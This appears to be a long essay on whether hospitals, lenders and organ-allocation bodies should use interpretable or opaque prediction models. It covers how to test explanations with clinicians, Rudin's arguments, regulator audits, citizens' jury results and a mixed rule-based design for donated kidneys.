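Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring. Together, the clinician studies give good evidence that accurate predictions help but mixed evidence that adding reasons helps further, so the hospital can't assume that the modified model will raise c from 10% to 30%.

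### Designing the hospital's own test

The hospital should compare groups of doctors using the two systems it might install. One group should use the opaque model, with post-hoc explanations if they have passed their tests, and a second should use the modified model with its reasons. A third, label-only group should see the modified model's predictions without the reasons, to show whether an improvement comes from the reasons or from the predictions. A fourth group without any model would show whether either system helps at all.

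If the hospital has too few doctors for separate groups, the same doctors can judge each case in stages. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image. They did this again at least a day later with the model's estimate, and a third time after at least another day with an explanation as well. Comparing the last two stages shows what the explanation adds to each clinician's judgement, but clinicians may also improve because they are seeing the image for the third time. Randomising the order, as in the EEG study, reduces that problem.

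The proportion of errors in the test affects the result. Bogani and colleagues showed people a wrong label for 20% of emails, although their model was wrong about only 7.7% of its test emails. Concepts raised people's accuracy on those errors by 13 points, which adds 2.6 points to joint accuracy when 20% of labels are wrong but only 1.0 when 7.7% are. A hospital that includes extra errors to save time should measure h and c separately and put the model's real accuracy into the formula. Even then, doctors who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward, so a realistic error rate is better if the hospital has the time.

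The test also needs enough wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in c from 10% to 30%, the hospital needs about 60 wrong outputs per group. Measuring h takes far more cases. If doctors overrule about 2% of correct outputs, estimating the difference in h between two groups to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,500 correct outputs per group. With a model that is 88% accurate, that means about 1,700 decisions per group, such as 43 doctors judging 40 cases each. The real numbers are higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, as do different doctors' decisions on the same case.

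Even a test of that size would measure the difference in joint accuracy only to within about 2 points. Detecting the 0.6-point gain in the opening example would take roughly 36,000 decisions per group. The hospital can more realistically test joint accuracy for non-inferiority, as it did for the models alone. Many published experiments also include too few decisions to detect small effects. The used-car experiment, with 3,840 decisions in all, could reliably detect only an overall effect of explanations of at least 3.7 points.

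The participants should be the doctors and nurses who will use the model, working with their usual records and about as much time as they have on a shift. Volunteers who have never treated a patient can't notice that a reason makes no medical sense, and doctors without time pressure may check reasons that they would ignore on a busy night.

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. The main result should therefore be the decisions people make. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring both how well people recover from the model's errors and how much trust and confidence they have. The hospital should count every doctor in their assigned group, including those who never open the explanation.

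The hospital can also test whether doctors use the content of the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced the real explanations for ten cases with faulty ones, made by shuffling the contributions among the features. The hospital could do the same with past cases, where no patient is at risk. If doctors decide equally well with the shuffled explanations, the real ones are probably only reassuring them.

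## Choosing between the opaque model and the modified one

These tests may not show which model is better for the hospital. It could easily find that the modified model is slightly less accurate, that its reasons are genuine, and that doctors decide about equally well with either model. Someone then has to judge how much accuracy to give up for the reasons, and which model to use by default when the evidence is weak.

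### Interpretable by default

When the stakes are high, Rudin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model. She proposes forbidding organisations to deploy an opaque model for certain decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would let them deploy it only if they reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, which would force them to try some.

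Rudin also argues that an opaque model can go wrong in ways that a test on clean data doesn't reveal. COMPAS, the court score, uses more than 130 factors. If the people filling in the form get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county, and a defendant could check those rules in a minute. Even a judge who knows that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime can't tell how far to adjust the score. The company profits from keeping its formula secret, while the prisoner suffers the consequences of a mistake.

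Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more work and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them, but she argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. She also concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning might do some good.

The stricter rule's main weakness is that it doesn't cover the hard case, in which the opaque model is more accurate. Rudin also doesn't say how large a difference in performance still counts as "equally well". In 2018, she wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. AsymMirai, which she later helped to develop, is close to a counterexample, since its AUC was about 0.05 lower than Mirai's on a task where errors can be fatal. The weaker rule avoids this objection because it requires only figures that a careful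 developer would have anyway.

### Tested accuracy is enough

The opposing argument starts from ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. Doctors' own judgement can be opaque too. When they guess how an elderly patient with several illnesses will respond to a drug, they draw on experience they can't fully put into words.

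Critics have called a general preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". On this view, a less accurate medical model means avoidable illness and death, so anyone who prefers it has to show that patients gain something in return. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly everything that matters about bridges. Nobody understands the body that well, so the critics argue that trust in a medical model should depend on its accuracy.

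Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. A model that doctors ignore can't help anyone, but the hospital can measure whether its doctors ignore the opaque model rather than guess.

A more serious problem with the comparison to drugs is that drug trials compare the outcomes of patients who get the drug with those of patients who don't. A test on stored records makes no such comparison, which is how the pneumonia networks could score well and still be dangerous. The argument is therefore much stronger for an opaque model that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial than for one that only has a good AUC. A drug also stays the same from year to year, while a change of file format made the kidney ultrasound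 model useless.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends opaque methods under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases introduced by their own choices. They should first test the method where other methods have already given answers. In other cases, they should trust its results only if independent methods agree. In one example, software trained on volunteers' classifications found 2,487 possible new asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. The scientists didn't need to know how the software worked because they could look at each trail. A hospital ward has a similar check if a nurse can examine the patient within minutes of a warning, but a lender has none for the applicants it turns away, because it can't observe whether they would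 have repaid.

Blackman makes a similar distinction in a 2025 review of the published arguments, finding the case against opaque algorithms compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Auditing a complex model

A regulator doesn't have to choose between understanding a whole model and trusting it blindly. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse a lender that wants accurate predictions and a regulator that also wants something else, such as similar approval rates for different groups. The regulator sees only a summary of the lender's model, namely the linear regression that best reproduces its predictions from a few chosen variables. The regulator can dictate the weights in that summary, and the lender decides the rest. The lender's model then has the form

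f(x) = Σₛ βₛxₛ + r(x),

where the regulator sets each weight βₛ and r is the remainder that the lender prefers.

Requiring a fully transparent model amounts to banning r. The regulator gains complete control but loses all the accuracy that r provides. Blattner and colleagues prove that this can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. In practice, that requires either a very large disagreement or a simple model that loses little accuracy.

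A regulator should choose variables for the summary that relate to its particular concern. Suppose that borrowers with a credit line secured on their home repay more reliably than others in good times and less reliably in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions would learn nothing about this pattern from the weight on past defaults, even if past defaults explained most of the model's predictions.

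Blattner and colleagues tested this with credit records from more than 200,000 borrowers and a boosted-tree model with over 500 features.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple transparent model | about 3.5 points |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, summary aimed at group differences | close to zero |

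The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. These results are good evidence that transparency alone doesn't make a model fair. They are weaker evidence against transparent models in general, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables. An additive model might have predicted much better, and a regulator could have adjusted its curves directly.

Targeted audits also work only for problems that somebody already suspects. No regulator could have aimed an audit at asthma before a readable model revealed the pattern. And even when an audit protects applicants as a group, none of them learns from it why the lender refused their application. The essay *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors use an opaque model well, though the experiments with clinicians give this only mixed support.

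### What the public prefers

When researchers asked members of the public to choose between a more accurate option and one that could explain its decisions, most chose accuracy, at least in medicine. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that most people would hesitate to trust an unexplained diagnostic tool that was wrong 2% of the time, even if the alternative was a doctor who could explain every decision but was wrong 15% of the time.

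In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry for five days each. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted after hearing expert witnesses on both sides.

| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
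|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The most accurate system won 86% and 92% of the votes in the two medical scenarios, but only 25% and 22% in the other two. Jurors thought that a patient mainly needs to know that a kidney is available, and one compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery. But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons for the decision to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice.

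The difference between medicine and the other fields may be partly due to the witnesses. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, not people it would assess. The organisers also set accuracy levels that made the choice clear, so the votes don't show what jurors would give up for one or two percentage points of accuracy.

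*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. When asked only about explanations, people rated them as important, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. Their ratings hardly depended on how accurate the AI was. But when people had to trade off explanations against accuracy, they tended to favour accuracy, even more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

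The preference was modest. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint of the slider. The question was also extreme, because one end of the slider was an AI that was "completely accurate" but couldn't be explained, and the other was an AI that could be fully explained but was "not at all accurate", which would make it unsuitable for allocating vaccines.

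Doctors may feel differently, because they have to answer for the decision. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for it. None of these studies shows whether explanations help anyone decide better, but they do suggest that a hospital shouldn't justify a less accurate model by saying patients want explanations, unless it has asked its own patients about the actual loss of accuracy.

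### Conditions that favour each model

Taken together, these arguments suggest five things to check.

| | Favours the opaque model | Favours the modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Stays outside the margin after a serious attempt to close it | Falls within the margin |
| Errors | Costly, and people can't catch them with the reasons | Cheap, or people catch them with the reasons |
| Outcomes | Known soon, for nearly every case | Known years later, or never for some cases |
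| Data | Stable | Changing with treatment, equipment or population |
| Reasons | Change no decision, and nobody has a right to them | Change decisions, or the law requires them |

A serious attempt at an interpretable model means at least tuning an additive model or, for images, using a longer list of concepts, and putting as much effort into it as into the opaque model.

High stakes alone aren't a reason to choose either model, because they make both the extra errors and the hidden faults more serious. The hospital still has to weigh the errors against the faults, as it did when setting the margin.

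The case for the modified model is stronger when outcomes take a long time to appear, because people can read the model before then. Staff on a hospital ward learn within a day whether a prediction was right, although treatment may have changed the outcome. Checking a breast cancer prediction may take five years, and reading the model may be the only way to find a fault before it has affected thousands of women.

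A program that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans could meet all five conditions for the opaque model, as long as the radiologist reads every scan the same day. A lender with an additive model 0.002 behind boosted trees should choose the additive model, since it must give applicants reasons. The ward falls between these two cases. Its outcomes arrive quickly, but a doctor who spots a faulty blood pressure reading will make a different decision.

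### When the evidence conflicts

Accuracy can't outweigh some findings. If the law requires a lender to give specific reasons and the lender can't show that its reasons are accurate, a higher AUC doesn't help. Good results on held-out data also don't outweigh the discovery of a dangerous pattern, such as the one for asthma.

When other evidence conflicts, patient outcomes count for more than doctors' decisions, and doctors' decisions count for more than the model's predictions alone. But the evidence that matters most is usually the least precise, so a user test that finds no difference is too weak to outweigh a clear accuracy gap. The hospital can instead use the formula for joint accuracy to check whether any plausible error-catching rate would reverse the choice.

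If a concept bottleneck's explanations fail the occlusion test, its predictions are as accurate as before, but the hospital has lost its reason for accepting a model less accurate than the opaque one. If the explanations pass, the hospital still needs evidence that they help someone.

Results from the hospital's own recent patients are stronger evidence than published benchmarks. Doctors' ratings of how helpful they find an explanation are the weakest evidence of benefit.

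The burden of proof can then depend on the margin. If the modified model's loss in performance is within the margin, Rudin's default is reasonable, and the hospital should switch unless the opaque model has some other proven advantage. If the loss is larger, the hospital should switch only if there is direct evidence that people make better decisions with the modified model.

### Readable rules for most kidneys, another model for the rest

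An organisation can use different models for different cases. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tested a mixed design for donated kidneys in October 2026 (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were not transplanted. The organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients in a ranked order, and the kidney deteriorates while transplant centres refuse it. Offering the kidney out of order can save time, but it passes over patients near the top of the list. The models therefore predict whether one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept the kidney.

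Let p be the probability of such an early acceptance. Keeping a kidney in the standard order costs 1 if nobody accepts it early, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Moving it out of order costs β if somebody would have accepted it early, so the expected cost is βp. Keeping it in order is at least as good when

1 − p ≤ βp, which means p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which makes a kidney stuck in the queue twice as bad as one that leaves it unnecessarily. This gives a threshold of 2/3. They trained their models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others.

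| Model | Accuracy | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Standard donor score, recalibrated | 0.739 | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.165 |
| Single decision tree | 0.788 | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.815 | 0.131 |
| Mixed design | 0.802 | 0.143 |

The single tree misclassified about 580 more kidneys in the test set than XGBoost did. The researchers didn't try an additive model, so they haven't yet made a serious attempt to close that gap.

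The mixed design has two sets of readable rules: those from the decision tree and 80 selected from the random forest. For each rule, the researchers used the matching kidneys in a separate validation set to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the share accepted early. A rule supports a decision only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3.

For example, one tree rule covers kidneys with a very poor donor score, extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3% to 7%, so the rule moves these kidneys out of order. Another rule covers kidneys with a good donor score but some scarring. Its interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the rule abstains.

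The design follows the rules if both sets support the same decision, or if one set supports a decision and the other abstains. Otherwise it refers the kidney for review. The rules were enough to decide 93.5% of the test kidneys. For the remaining 6.5%, the researchers used XGBoost's decisions as a stand-in for those of expert reviewers.

### What would justify 9.1%

The average cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. Among the test kidneys, this amounts to roughly 216 more left in a queue where nobody accepted them early, and about 70 more moved out of order needlessly. The 9.1% depends on β, so an organisation that weighed the two errors differently would get a different figure.

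The mixed design also flagged fewer of the discarded kidneys that might have been saved. Of 2,738 discarded test kidneys with reasonably good donor scores, it would have offered 1,920 out of order, compared with 2,079 for XGBoost. The test set is 15% of the study's kidneys from six and a half years, or about one year's worth, so the difference is about 160 kidneys a year. Some of these would still have gone unused, and the data can't show who would have accepted them out of order.

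About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one set of rules supported a decision. A stricter version follows the rules only when both sets support the same decision. It uses the rules for 79.4% of kidneys, and its average cost is only 3.1% higher than XGBoost's.

Better human review could justify either version. In the main version, reviewers would have to avoid about nine tenths of the cost of XGBoost's errors on the 1,393 referred kidneys, which is hardly realistic. In the stricter version, they would have to avoid only about a tenth of the cost of its errors on the 4,453 referred kidneys, though they would have three times as many to review. The study didn't test any human reviewers. An organisation could also have people review XGBoost's least certain cases, so having good reviewers isn't necessarily a reason to choose the mixed design.

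Pollack and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because people can inspect the rules. Experts can read 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 separate decisions. One rule applies only to kidneys recovered in 2019 or earlier, so readers can see that it will never apply to a new kidney. This matters because the share of kidneys accepted early fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The researchers split donors at random across those years, so their test doesn't show how well any of the models would perform on next year's kidneys.

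They also had an AI agent compare the 113 rules with medical literature that it chose. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight move kidneys out of order because of signs of acute injury, although recent studies suggest such kidneys often work about as well as others. Clinicians have not yet checked these recommendations.

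The studies suggest that the kidneys covered by the six rules are good, but the rules predict that transplant centres will refuse them. If the organisation reversed the rules and put these kidneys back in the standard order before the centres changed their habits, the kidneys could deteriorate in the queue. The audit's most useful result may be a list of kidneys that centres should stop refusing.

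The best argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that patients who are passed over deserve a reason. Earlier research found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of order, and a published rule gives bypassed patients something to contest. The juries' votes don't count against this argument, because their scenario was about matching a kidney to a patient, not passing anyone over. But a regulator worried mainly about unequal treatment could run a targeted audit on XGBoost instead, without losing accuracy. On the present evidence, the stricter version is easier to defend than the one with a 9.1% greater loss.

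A mixed design is harder to justify on the ward, because the rules would cover the obvious patients and leave doctors with unexplained predictions for the uncertain ones, where they most need an explanation to check. The hospital could instead show both models' predictions for every patient, as van der Veer and colleagues suggest for medical software, and ask doctors to look again when the two disagree. The hospital would have to test this display too, because agreement between two assessments misled the people judging used cars.
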